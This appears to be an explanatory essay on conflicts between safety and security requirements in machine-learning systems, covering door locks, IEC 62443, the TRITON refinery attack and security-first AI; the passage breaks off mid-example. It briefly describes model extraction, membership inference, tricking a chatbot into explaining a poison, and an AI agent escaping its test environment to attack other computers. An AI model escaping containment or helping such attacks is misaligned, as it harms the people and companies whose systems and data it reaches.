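# Conflicts between safety and security requirements in machine-learning systems, and how they are resolved

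## What it means for safety and security requirements to conflict

A safety requirement is meant to prevent harm to people, property or the environment, while a security requirement is meant to protect a system and its data from people who would enter, alter or copy them without permission. Designers can often meet both, but sometimes meeting one makes the other harder or impossible to meet. The usual example is an electrically locked door in a power cut. If the door unlocks when the power fails, people can escape a fire, but a burglar can walk in. If it stays locked, it keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside. Similar conflicts now arise in driverless cars, medical devices and online AI services that use machine learning. Engineers call a system ML-enabled if a model trained on data performs at least one of its functions.

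### The locked door

*Fail safe vs. fail secure*, Greene's guide for people who specify building hardware, defines a fail-safe lock as one that needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks when the power fails. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Outside the door trade, the terms are broader. A system is fail-safe if a failure leaves it in the state least harmful to people, fail-secure (or fail-closed) if a failure leaves access denied, and fail-open if a failure leaves access granted. On an escape route, fail-safe and fail-open are equivalent, which is probably why people confuse them. But a valve on a tank of toxic gas that springs shut when the power fails is fail-safe even though it closes.

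Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, compared fourteen formal methods for analysing safety and security together, using the example of a locked door. One method represents a conflict as a single event that feeds both a safety branch and a security branch, with a NOT gate on one of the two connections. For the door, the shared event is "locked". Suppose that during a power cut, the probability of a fire is *f*, the probability that an intruder tries the door is *a*, and the probability that the door is locked is *q*, all independent. The chance of people being trapped is *f* × *q*, and the chance of a break-in is *a* × (1 − *q*). Changing *q* lowers one and raises the other, and both can be zero only if there are no fires or no intruders.

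The formula also suggests a solution, which is to use a separate *q* for each requirement. Lock makers did this long ago. Greene explains that the terms fail-safe and fail-secure describe only the outer side of the door, and that most products of either type let people leave from the inside. The textbook example therefore overstates the problem for someone trying to leave an ordinary room.

A conflict remains when the person in danger is on the locked side of a door. Someone who flees into a stairwell and meets smoke below needs to get back onto another floor, through a door that normally keeps strangers from entering from the stairwell. According to iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012, since revised), the 2024 edition of the International Building Code requires electrified stairwell locks to open on a signal from emergency staff, on a fire alarm, or on loss of power. An intruder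 can cause at least two of those conditions, and Kolb and colleagues mention setting off a fire alarm to release a lock as a known trick.

Fire safety does not always favour a door that unlocks when the power fails. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) cites a rule that electric strikes, the powered plates in a door frame that release the latch, must be fail-secure on fire-rated doors. An unlatched fire door can swing open and let the fire through. Which state is safe therefore depends on which harm the designer has in mind, and two safety requirements can conflict even when security is not a concern.

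### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Security engineers have long used "fail-safe" in nearly the reverse sense. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists "fail-safe defaults" among its principles for designing protection into computers, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it.

They reason that a mistake in a list of who may enter tends to shut out somebody who should get in, and that person soon complains. A mistake in a list of who may not enter tends to admit somebody who should stay out, and nobody may notice. Menon and Vidalis, comparing safety and security law, describe the same asymmetry between breaches, which can go on undetected, and accidents, which are usually visible at once.

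Denying access by default works well for a file store, where a user who is wrongly locked out can complain and have the mistake fixed. It works less well in a hospital, where a locked-out doctor's complaint may come too late to help the patient. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates this principle, called fail-safe defaults, with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use and insiders may use only in an emergency. The principle itself has no exception for emergencies. If a specification says only that a service "shall fail safe", a safety team and a security team can both sign it and then build systems that respond to failure in opposite ways. It is clearer to call denying access "fail-secure" or "fail-closed" and keep "fail-safe" for the outcome that harms people least.

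### Drawing the line between safety and security

The meanings of "safety" and "security" are not fully settled. Several languages have one word for both. Kriaa (2016), in a thesis on industrial control systems, gives German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* as examples. Safety engineering dates from the 1950s and cyber security from the 1960s, and McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, observes that the two disciplines have never been well integrated.

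Kriaa distinguishes safety from security by the origin of the risk, with safety dealing with accidents and security with malice. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes separate Chinese words for the two concepts, reports that the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby use a different distinction. They define safety as concerning harm that the system may do to its surroundings, and security as concerning harm that the surroundings may do to the system.

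The tests give the same result for the door but different results for misuse. Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. The origin test places this under security because it is an attack, and Lin and colleagues classify deliberate tricks of this kind the same way. The direction test places it under safety because the harm travels outwards from the system. Officials have not settled the matter either. Zhao notes that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put criminal misuse at the centre of its work.

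The test by direction works better for studying conflicts, because a conflict arises between two things worth protecting, whatever the cause of the threat. The lock presents the same choice between opening and staying shut whether an arsonist or a faulty heater started the fire. Under this test, safety requirements cover harm that people do by misusing an AI service, and security requirements protect the system, its data and its model. Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy separately from security, but protecting personal data depends on many of the same controls and conflicts with safety in the same way, so it belongs with the security requirements.

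Zhao gives an example of what goes wrong when a project blurs the terms "safety" and "security". A developer claims that a driverless car has a countermeasure for every identified hazard. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes what the car's perception system classifies as an obstacle. This security threat defeats the safety claim. If the project's documents use one word for both, reviewers may ask whether the hazard list is complete and never ask for evidence about the update channel.

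### Conflict is one of four interactions

Safety and security can affect each other in ways other than conflict. *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009), by Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and a colleague, describes a range from reinforcement to "strong antagonism". A year later Piètre-Cambacédès settled on four types of relation, and Kriaa gives examples of each.

In a conditional dependency, one requirement holds only if the other does. Railway signalling keeps trains apart only as long as nobody tampers with the signals, so the trains' safety depends on the security of the signalling. Security can also depend on safety, because after an accident, safety alarms may take priority on the operators' screens and crowd out warnings of an intrusion.

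In mutual reinforcement, a measure taken for safety also helps security, or the reverse. Engineers commonly attach a short checksum to a message so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code is computed with a secret key that the sender and receiver share, so it detects both accidental corruption and deliberate tampering and can replace the checksum.

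Antagonism is the technical name for conflict. Besides the door, Kriaa repeats a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. A thief in custody explained that jumping on the roof unlocked the doors. The designers had wanted the doors to open after a rollover, which the car detected by the weight on its roof. The story is second-hand and doesn't name the maker, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. Karanikas (2018) cites a plainer case from aviation, the locked cockpit door, which keeps out hijackers but can also keep out a crew member who urgently needs to get in.

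The last type is independence. A second identical computer protects against a hardware fault but does not improve security, because it has the same vulnerabilities as the first. Kriaa thinks such cases are worth recording because teams too often assume that a safety review will also catch security problems.

The type of relationship between two requirements depends on the system, so the same measure can reinforce safety in one system and conflict with it in another. Authentication codes reinforce safety where there is enough bandwidth and message space for them. The CAN bus, the network that links the control units inside a car, has little bandwidth and very short messages. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, a method for managing trade-offs in car design, explain that engineers had to use lightweight authentication there so that the bus could still perform its other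 functions. They treat this as an early trade-off between car safety and cyber security.

The literature is a poor guide to how common conflicts are compared with the other three kinds of interaction. *From antagonisms to synergies* found that researchers concentrate on harmful interactions, scarcely analyse helpful ones, and study the effect of security on safety far more than the reverse. Anyone who reads only about conflicts will probably overestimate how often they happen. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the exact nature of the interaction is "still ill-understood", and none of their fourteen methods had a measure for the trade-off.

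### What a learned component adds

An engineer can write down what should cause a lock to open or close, but nobody can do the same for everything a trained model should do. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, explains that the data specify what a machine-learning component should do, and that this specification always has gaps because nobody can collect every camera image paired with every laser scan. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly between the examples it has seen, which it may not. The report describes an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

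According to the committee, existing methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow classes of manipulated input and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing and on monitoring the model in service. The committee expects interpretability, uncertainty estimates and run-time monitoring to matter more for learned components than for ordinary software.

Failure is also harder to define in a machine-learning system. A spring can respond to a power cut, but a model given inputs unlike its training data usually keeps producing answers in the normal format. The detector meant to catch this may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes. Before choosing between fail-safe and fail-secure designs, developers have to decide what counts as a failure and accept that the detector will sometimes be wrong.

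The model is also worth stealing. Lin and colleagues count its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data among the assets that security has to protect. Even if the owner guards the file of weights perfectly, attackers can still take much of the model's value through its answers. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many queries and trains a copy on the queries and answers. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a given record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data, typically from how the model responds to that record. Attackers can do both while using the service exactly as a paying customer would.

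These facts explain why learned components produce so many conflicts. Because the specification has gaps, safety engineers need evidence from the working model, such as confidence scores, explanations, logs and access for outside examiners. Much of that evidence would also help someone copy the model or learn whose data went into it. Lin and colleagues point out that transparency which helps with debugging may reveal weaknesses to attackers. According to the National Academies committee, a system in an open environment such as a public road has to keep collecting data on unfamiliar objects and retraining. That means more stored footage of passers-by and an update channel that an attacker could try to take over.

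Security measures can also hurt safety. Adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on manipulated inputs, may make it less accurate on ordinary ones. But Lin and colleagues expect some techniques that make models more robust in general to improve both safety and security. Ordinary software also keeps logs that leak information, so machine-learning systems differ from it partly in degree. How much a particular score or log reveals should be measured case by case.

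### Eight disputes and four ways to settle them

The following disputes over ML-enabled systems all have the structure of the door.

| Dispute | Safety requirement | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard stops working | Keep the service available to people who depend on it | Refuse access until the safeguard works again |
| A driverless vehicle in an emergency | Let responders stop or move it | Let no unauthorised person command it |
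| Medical devices and patient records | Open at once to whoever is treating the patient | Open only to users with permission |
| Confidence scores | Show users how sure the model is | Give attackers no extra signal for copying the model |
| Explanations | Show users why the model decided as it did | Reveal little about the model and its training data |
| Event recording | Record enough to reconstruct an accident | Collect and keep as little personal data as possible |
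| Customers' prompts | Keep them long enough to detect misuse | Delete them early |
| Certifiers and auditors | Let them examine the model closely | Let as few people as possible near the weights |

Engineers, regulators and researchers take four main views of how to settle these conflicts. Some want a rule, fixed in advance, that the function protecting people takes priority. Others want security to take priority, because an attacker who gets into a system can switch off or exploit its safety functions. A third group rejects any fixed rule and weighs each conflict by its risks. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, for example, bring a carmaker's safety and security teams together at set points in development to agree on trade-offs. The rest would redesign the system until it meets both requirements, as lock makers did with locks that let people out from the inside whether or not the power is on.

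## The case for putting safety functions first

Industrial safety engineers start from the fact that a death or a lost hand is permanent, whereas a company can restore a wiped computer from a backup and replace a stolen password. According to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview by an alliance within the International Society of Automation (ISA), an attack on office computers mainly causes financial and privacy losses, while an attack on a plant's control system can also kill people or damage the environment. Office security traditionally ranks confidentiality first, followed by integrity and availability, while industrial security ranks safety first and confidentiality last.

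Some security losses, such as leaked medical records or copied model weights, are also permanent. The argument for putting safety first therefore depends on the severity of injuries as well as their permanence, and it is strongest when a security failure would only interrupt service or lose money.

Safety engineers also argue that a safety function is not really a safety function if a security control can block it. Suppose a plant requires that its emergency shutdown fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the valves and wiring fail once in 2,000. The plant then requires an operator to log in before the shutdown will act, and the login server is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the two kinds of fault are independent, the shutdown now fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0005) × (1 − 0.001), or about 1.5 times in 1,000, which misses the target. During an attack the faults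 are not independent, because whoever causes the emergency can take down the login server first, and then the shutdown fails every time.

### The rule on essential functions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and ISA develop the IEC 62443 series of security standards for industrial control systems. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Evaluation planning for the asset owner* (2026) cites an industry report in which the series was the most frequently used standard for compliance work on computers that control physical equipment.

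Part 3-3 of the series covers whole control systems. In its introduction, IEC (2013) warns that protecting a plant against attackers should never put its essential functions at risk, emergency procedures among them, and that office security measures, as companies often deploy them, can do so. Clause 4.2 makes the principle a requirement. In ISAGCA's summary, security measures shall not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports doing so.

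An essential function is one that a plant needs to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment it controls. ISAGCA names three: the safety function that brings the process to a safe state, the control function, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. Engineers call the corresponding failures loss of protection, loss of control and loss of view. The rule puts three constraints on designers:

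- Access control must not prevent an essential function from operating. A shutdown that waits for a password breaks this constraint.
- Essential functions must continue if the firewall around part of the plant closes completely and cuts that part off from everything else.
- An attacker who floods the network with traffic must not be able to stop the safety functions from acting.

The detailed requirements of Part 3-3 reflect the same priority. A control system has to limit repeated failed logins and lock idle screens, but the guidance makes exceptions for workstations where operators may have to respond to an emergency immediately.

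The rule differs from a plain "safety first" in two ways. It protects availability as well as safety, so a security measure that halts production can break it even if nobody is endangered. It also lets a plant allow a security measure to interfere with an essential function if the plant has assessed the risk. For instance, the standard includes an optional requirement that two people approve any action that could seriously affect the process. This slows the operator's control of the equipment, which is an essential function. A plant might reasonably accept the delay for a command that raises a pressure limit, but the same delay would be hard to justify for a shutdown. The rule therefore applies by default, and an engineer who wants an exception has to make the case for it.

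Non-essential functions get no such protection. IEC notes that some facilities may class engineering support, for example, as non-essential, and accepts that a security action may sometimes interrupt such a function temporarily. Most of the work in applying the rule is deciding which functions are essential.

### Components and the 2026 draft

A company that makes controllers or network switches does not know which functions will be essential in the plants that buy its products, but it can still build one that makes the rule impossible to follow. For example, a controller that stops working when its security log is full could block a shutdown in any of those plants. IEC 62443-4-2, published in 2019, covers individual components, and its first common constraint is support of essential functions.

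That clause may soon change in Europe. In February 2026 CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, put out a draft amendment for comment, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft would replace the whole clause with one sentence, which requires a component to adhere to constraints related to a larger system's essential functions if the supplier's stated intended use foresees the component going into that system. Whether the duty applies would therefore depend on how the supplier describes the product. The draft cites clause 4 of Part 3-3 only as an example of such constraints, so other sets of constraints could also qualify.

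The draft keeps "essential function" as a defined term and changes only its number. It deletes a separate constraint on least privilege, the principle that each user should have only the permissions their job requires. It also adds a full method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for each requirement.

Those criteria may matter more in practice than the new sentence. One requirement is that components identify and authenticate each other, and the accompanying guidance calls it essential that these checks do not prevent local emergency actions. The acceptance criteria for that requirement cover only whether the authentication takes place. A component that blocks an emergency action could therefore meet them, and the problem would be missed unless the evaluator caught it under the clause on essential functions. For human users, the guidance lets an administrator disable the login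 where physical access to the equipment is already controlled, as in a locked control room.

### Ranking or compatibility

IEC covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly, in a separate series, IEC 61508. IEC TR 63069 (IEC, 2019) is a technical report on applying the two series together. Its layout suggests that safety and security should be made compatible rather than ranked. Safety and security activities each have their own domain, people and standard, and both risk assessments feed into a higher-level assessment. The report also treats trade-off analysis as a topic of its own, and engineers would have little need for that analysis if safety always took priority.

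The report also defines a "security environment" as an area where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. If the analysis of a safety function assumes such an environment, the safety claim depends on the security claim.

A year later, IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) also aimed to coordinate the two disciplines so that they avoid conflicts during risk assessment, design and operation. Among these documents, the clearest priority for safety functions is therefore in a security standard, as a requirement that security engineers not break them. This does not mean that safety engineers may ignore security.

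### The rule applied to a robot

In a hypothetical factory, a robot arm works beside people. A camera feeds a model trained to detect people, and the arm slows down when the model detects someone nearby. The operator gives commands from a panel after logging in through a central server.

The engineer first separates the robot's essential functions from the non-essential ones. The essential functions are stopping the arm, slowing it near people, controlling it and showing the operator its status. Remote diagnostics and model updates are non-essential because the robot can work safely for a while without them.

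The next step is to work out, for each security control, what happens to the essential functions if the control fails or wrongly refuses somebody.

| Security control | How it could block an essential function | Design that follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Login before any command | The server is down, so nobody can send a stop | A stop button wired directly to the arm's power, with login only for restarting or changing settings |
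| Lockout after failed logins | An attacker enters wrong passwords until the operator's account locks | No lockout on the panel beside the robot |
| Firewall that closes during an attack | It cuts the arm off from a detection model on a remote server | The model runs on a computer inside the robot's own zone |
| Signature check on the model file | The check fails and the arm has no detector | The check runs before the arm moves, and the arm will not start without a detector |

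Flooding the network should not disable the stop button, which has its own wire. If the slowing function needs messages from the camera, the arm should slow down when those messages are missing.

The engineer should not simply remove every security control that could interfere with an essential function, because some of these controls also protect essential functions. The signature check, for example, helps prevent an attacker from replacing the model with one that cannot detect people. Running the check only when the arm is still keeps this protection and removes most of the danger.

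The rule also does not address gaps in the detector's training data, which may cause it to miss a person crouching behind a crate even when every security control works. An engineer would therefore add a simpler device that does not depend on the model, such as a light beam that cuts the power when somebody crosses it.

Engineers consider any remaining interference in the risk assessment. For example, a visitor could press the stop button as a joke. The lost production would reduce availability, which the definition of essential functions covers alongside safety. Engineers accept this loss because otherwise an injured person's colleague could not stop the arm. They have to check separately that stopping is safe, since a stopped arm could keep somebody pinned.

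### Whether anyone can list the safety functions

The rule depends on a list of essential functions, and engineers do not always agree on that list, even for industrial equipment. ISAGCA notes that some plants may count the historical record of the process as essential. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 CIP Essential function and verification details* (Kumar, 2025), a document for testing a product against Part 4-2, defines an essential function as a business function somewhere between "mission-critical and important", and gives payroll as an example. A tester who used that definition could confirm that a product keeps its essential functions running without ever testing a shutdown.

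Safety functions are much harder to separate out in a general-purpose AI model. The same chatbot may write a poem for one user, explain a drug dose to a second and talk to a third who is thinking of suicide. Whether an answer protects somebody depends on who asked and why. All three answers come from the same model through the same channel, so the company cannot put the safety functions on a separate wire as a robot maker can. It also cannot test them in the usual way. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, includes "system is deterministic" among the assumptions it examines, and that assumption fails for many chatbots because they choose their words partly at random.

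Defenders of the rule can reply that essential functions should be listed for the system that uses the model. A hospital that builds a dosing assistant knows that showing the dose limit is essential and that suggesting a friendlier wording is not. Under IEC 62443, the plant already identifies its essential functions, and the component supplier makes sure the product can support them. By analogy, a model supplier would have to tell the hospital what happens when a filter fails or an account locks, and offer a way to keep the essential functions working.

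This works for a hospital with engineers, but less well when the public uses the chatbot directly, because there is no integrator between the supplier and the user. The supplier can still list some functions of the service, such as showing a crisis line or letting staff shut the model down. But a filter that refuses to help make a poison is also a safety function, and protecting it may mean refusing more requests when something breaks, including requests from people who depend on the service. Putting safety first doesn't resolve this conflict, because both sides concern safety.

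### Attackers and the function that always wins

An attacker who knows that one function overrides all the others has a reason to attack it. Setting off a fire alarm to release a door lock works because the alarm always overrides the lock. An attacker who gets inside the safety system can do worse and disable the protection itself, as the intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 had the means to do.

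Defenders of the rule answer by distinguishing between using a safety function and changing it. Anyone beside the robot may press stop, but only a few authenticated people may alter the circuit or the model behind it. Safety engineers have written security into their own standards. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) explains that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, which covers safety systems in the process industries, requires a security risk assessment to identify those systems' vulnerabilities. ISAGCA's overview of the risk-assessment standard in the 62443 series likewise lists safety-related equipment among the assets to keep in a separate zone. A safety function can thus have priority when it acts, while its settings have the strongest security in the plant.

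That reply deals with tampering, but an attacker could still trigger the function under false pretences. How much that matters depends on whether the safe state is useful to the attacker. Stopping a robot only causes disruption, but opening a door lets an intruder into the building, and a robber may want a car to stop. Designers can limit the attacker's gain by narrowing the response, for instance by releasing only the doors on the escape route, or by requiring the person who triggers it to be physically present. A remote stop command needs more protection than a button on the machine because someone could send it from anywhere to a thousand machines at once.

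False triggers can also undermine the protection that the rule was meant to guarantee, because operators who face several needless stops a day have a reason to tape over the sensor or bypass the button. The best answer from the rule's defenders is to record each activation and compare false triggers with real emergencies. If most activations are false, engineers should make the trigger harder to abuse, but without requiring a login from someone trying to help an injured colleague.

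## The case for putting security first

Defenders of the safety-first rule already accept that a safety function's settings need the strongest security in the plant. People who would put security first go further, with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They argue that nobody can count on a safety function in an emergency if an intruder can change it, so designers have to secure a system before they can promise that it is safe.

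*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) uses the slogan as its subtitle and explains what it means for a safety case, the structured argument a developer uses to justify the claim that a system is safe. A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence to support each. The paper's example is an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The top claim is that the device does its job properly in use. The outline supports this with claims about how the device was bought, set up and designed, and with a claim that it will cope with future events. The original outline considers only "benign" events, such as a component failure.

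They then asked what each claim would have to cover if somebody were hostile.

| Claim in the safety case | What the developer must add if attackers are possible |
|---|---|
| The device matches the one that evaluators tested | Whether anybody in the supply chain altered it |
| Staff configured it correctly | Who can reach the configuration tools, and who checks their changes |
| Developers dealt with weaknesses in the software | Development tools that insert malicious code or deliberately hide a fault |
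| The device will go on working properly | Attacks after delivery, and defences that weaken as attackers improve |

The hazards stay the same when security is taken into account, but the developer has to reassess how likely each one is to cause an accident. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a "significant portion" of the safety case has to address security explicitly, though they leave the wording of several claims unchanged. People often go further and say that every claim in a safety case assumes that nobody has tampered with the system. This stronger version is reasonable as a point about evidence, because a test result may not apply if somebody has altered the device since the test.

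Suppose worn valves and faulty wiring make a plant's emergency shutdown fail once in 1,000 emergencies. If there is also a 1% chance that an intruder has disabled it by the time it is needed, it fails about 11 times in 1,000, and perfect valves and wiring would only reduce that to 10. The 1% is invented, but tampering would be the larger cause of failure at any figure above 0.1%.

### The TRITON attack

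Safety engineers used to rely on special-purpose equipment and on an "air gap", meaning that the safety system had no connection to outside networks. Bloomfield and colleagues warned that the air gap often did not exist. Four years later, intruders reached the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia.

The plant used Triconex safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. These controllers monitor the process for dangerous conditions and shut equipment down without human approval, but they do not run it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which reconstructs the attack from public reports, finds that the intruders had entered the plant owner's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall. From there they reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and planted malware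 now known as TRITON.

On 2 June the intruders accidentally shut down one controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and blamed a mechanical fault. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. On the evening of 4 August, six infected controllers triggered another shutdown. E&E News reported in 2019 that control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked further and found the malware after noticing strange traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which are normally kept apart. The refinery was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

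A safety feature had exposed the attack. Each controller has redundant processors that check one another's program code, mainly to catch faulty hardware. After the intruders' changes, the check failed, so the controllers put the plant into its safe state.

The intruders probably did not mean to stop the plant. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) announced the indictment of a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the malware to disable a refinery's safety system while everything appeared normal, so that they could cause damage and injure people nearby. The announcement does not name the refinery. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, was more cautious, saying in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2017) that it had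 "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the means to cause physical damage. E&E News's sources believed that the intruders wanted to keep their access and wait for the right moment, but their final goal remains unknown.

According to a US government analysis quoted by SecurityWeek, disabling the safety system would not by itself make a healthy process misbehave, but the malware could be "very damaging" if combined with an attack on the process.

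TRITON is strong evidence that capable attackers will target safety systems, and that engineers who expect only benign faults can miss their attacks. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 warning signs before the August shutdown and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them, though they are easier to recognise in hindsight. The incident is poor evidence, however, of how often such attacks happen. ICS-CERT's *HatMan*, a US government report that uses another name for the malware, called its ability to compromise a safety system "nearly unprecedented". In 2022 the FBI warned that attackers would probably keep targeting these systems. Both judgements can be right, so the risk is hard to quantify.

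### Why accident statistics do not carry over

Safety engineers estimate how often a component will fail from records of how often similar components have failed. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) lists the assumptions behind this method: that the system changes little over time, that components fail independently and at random, and that the people who work with the system are honest. An attacker can break all of these assumptions.

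An intruder can invalidate a safety estimate that assumes failures are independent. Suppose a refinery has one dangerous pressure surge a year, and its safety system is out of action 0.1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, a surge will occur while the safety system is out of action about once in 1,000 years. But an intruder who controls both the process and the safety system can disable the protection and then cause a surge, so the 1,000-year figure can't be used to predict when this will happen.

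Adding a second safety controller has the same limitation. If the two fail independently, the expected interval between accidents rises to a million years. But someone who knows how to disable one controller can usually disable an identical one, as the six infected controllers at Petro Rabigh illustrate. Menon and Vidalis list this among the conflicts between safety and security, because safety engineers use redundancy to protect against random failures, whereas attackers choose which components to disable.

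Past records are also less useful for predicting attacks than accidents, because the chance of an attack can jump overnight when somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software. Vendors often keep flaws secret until they have a fix. Engineers can draw an attack tree, a diagram of how an attack might succeed, much as they draw fault trees for accidents. But StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that nobody can show that an attack tree is complete. They want plants to reassess security risk whenever the threat changes, instead of on fixed dates.

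The usual formula for risk, likelihood multiplied by consequence, also needs care when the threat is an attacker. Menon and Vidalis explain that a worse consequence can increase an attacker's motivation, so engineers cannot treat likelihood and consequence as independent. A nearby town doesn't make a corroded valve more likely to leak, but it may make an attacker more likely to sabotage the valve.

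Tanks of toxic gas are a simple example of the effect. A company can keep one tank at each of two sites, or a single tank twice the size at one site. Suppose that losing a small tank causes harm *C*, losing the large one causes harm 2*C*, and every tank has the same chance *p* of leaking by accident. The expected harm from accidents is then 2*pC* for both designs. Now suppose that the chance of an attack on a tank is *k* times the harm it would do. The expected harm from attacks is 2*kC*² for the two small tanks and 4*kC*², twice as much, for the large one.

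A carmaker that installs the same machine-learning model in a million cars may reduce accidents, because it can test and improve that model thoroughly. But sharing one model also gives an attacker a reason to attack the update server instead of a single car.

Worse consequences make an attack more likely mainly when the attacker wants to do harm, as prosecutors allege in the TRITON case. A criminal who wants a ransom may prefer a target where nobody will die, to avoid attention from the police. StJohn-Green and Wetherill also note that ransomware aimed at office computers can hit a plant by accident.

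### The same argument for AI

Tallam (2025) applies the argument to AI in *Security-First AI*, a position paper that reports no experiments. The paper defines AI security as protecting data, models and the systems that process them, and AI safety as making sure a system works as intended and does not cause harm by accident. Tallam argues that developers should first secure the data, the model and the infrastructure, then add safety measures such as transparency and accountability, and then keep improving both as attacks change.

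The argument for putting security first is that each safety measure relies on something an attacker could corrupt. Poisoned training data can make a model unreliable before anyone has tested its behaviour. Inputs crafted by an attacker can manipulate a model trained to follow human values. Auditors learn little from a system's logs if an intruder can edit them. The same reasoning supports protecting a model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the company's filters. It also supports containing AI agents, since one that escaped its test environment could attack other companies' computers.

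The claim is easier to defend because Tallam defines security broadly, to include resistance to crafted inputs, which many engineers would count as part of making a model reliable. But a secure model can make mistakes. The classifier that relied on snow to recognise bears would still fail on grass, however well its owner protected the training data. Some techniques in Tallam's first phase, such as adversarial training, may also reduce safety, so a developer who completed the security phase before checking safety might have to start again.

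### Whether every security control should win

Even if safety depends on security, that does not mean every security control should win every conflict. For example, if an electronic lock on a chemical store keeps out a firefighter who is trying to reach an unconscious worker but is not authorised to enter, the worker may die.

Security teams can cause the same problem when they respond to an attack. They often isolate a compromised computer or shut it down and restore a backup. Menon and Vidalis warn that isolating one part of a larger system is not necessarily fail-safe, and that an immediate shutdown can undermine the gradual loss of function that safety engineers plan for. A security team sometimes lets an attack continue to gather evidence or protect more valuable assets, whereas a safety team would want to end the harm at once. StJohn-Green and Wetherill add that common office security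 controls can slow a plant's control system more than it can tolerate.

The slogan is also too strong for individual components. A blog post from Imperial College London reports the objection that a system can be safe with insecure components if its designers limit what those components can do. If an intruder took over the factory robot's remote diagnostics, for example, the hard-wired stop button would still work. Engineers need to secure whatever the safety argument relies on, and they have less to secure if it relies on less software.

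Supporters of putting security first most often reply that availability is part of security, alongside confidentiality and integrity, so a lock that keeps out a firefighter is a security failure. This is true by the usual definition, but it only moves the dispute inside the security team, which still has to choose between keeping strangers out and letting the firefighter in.

A better reply is that attackers can also use an emergency bypass built for rescuers. A lockout may harm one person, but a bypass that works on every controller of the same type could endanger every plant that uses those controllers. A lockout is also obvious immediately, while the TRITON intruders kept their access for two months after the first shutdown. This is a good reason to restrict who can change a safety function, but a weaker reason to restrict who can use it.

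The advice that followed TRITON restricts changes to a safety controller's program but not the shutdown itself. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only those controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, which is selected with a physical key on the controller. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode, and to remove the key and keep it secure. An engineer who cannot find the key has to wait to change the program, but the controller can still shut the plant down in the meantime. A password on the shutdown would also stop some attackers, but it could stop the operator too, which the essential-functions rule is meant to prevent.

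Tallam's version can also be read as advice about the order of work, which is much easier to accept. A team can study threats before it settles the safety design without deciding that security overrides safety in every conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues do not claim that it always does, and they expect "trade-offs or compromises" between security controls and the reliability that safety needs. They also expect developers to struggle to show that they have reduced security risks as far as is reasonably practicable, the test British law applies to safety risks. To reach a compromise, a developer has to compare the harm from a lockout, which past incidents may help to estimate, with the harm from an attack that may never have happened before.

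## The case for weighing each conflict by its risks

Some engineers would rather not decide in advance whether safety or security takes priority. A strict ranking would treat a password on a robot's stop button the same as a password on a remote command that stops a thousand robots, although the second is much easier to justify. They want developers to look for conflicts deliberately, compare ways to resolve each one, and record each decision and the reasons for it.

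Supporters of the other views already allow some exceptions and compromises. The hard part is comparing the risks, because blocking a rescuer and letting a model be copied harm different people in different ways.

### Finding conflicts in the requirements

A team has to notice a conflict before it can weigh it, but safety and security engineers usually work on separate documents. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, point out that safety assessments often exist only as ordinary text, which software cannot easily analyse. They propose attaching a short formal requirement to each safety mechanism and each security countermeasure. Software then lists the signals in each requirement. If a safety requirement and a security requirement share a signal, they may conflict.

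Their example is a fire door with two requirements:

- If there is a fire, the emergency door unlocks.
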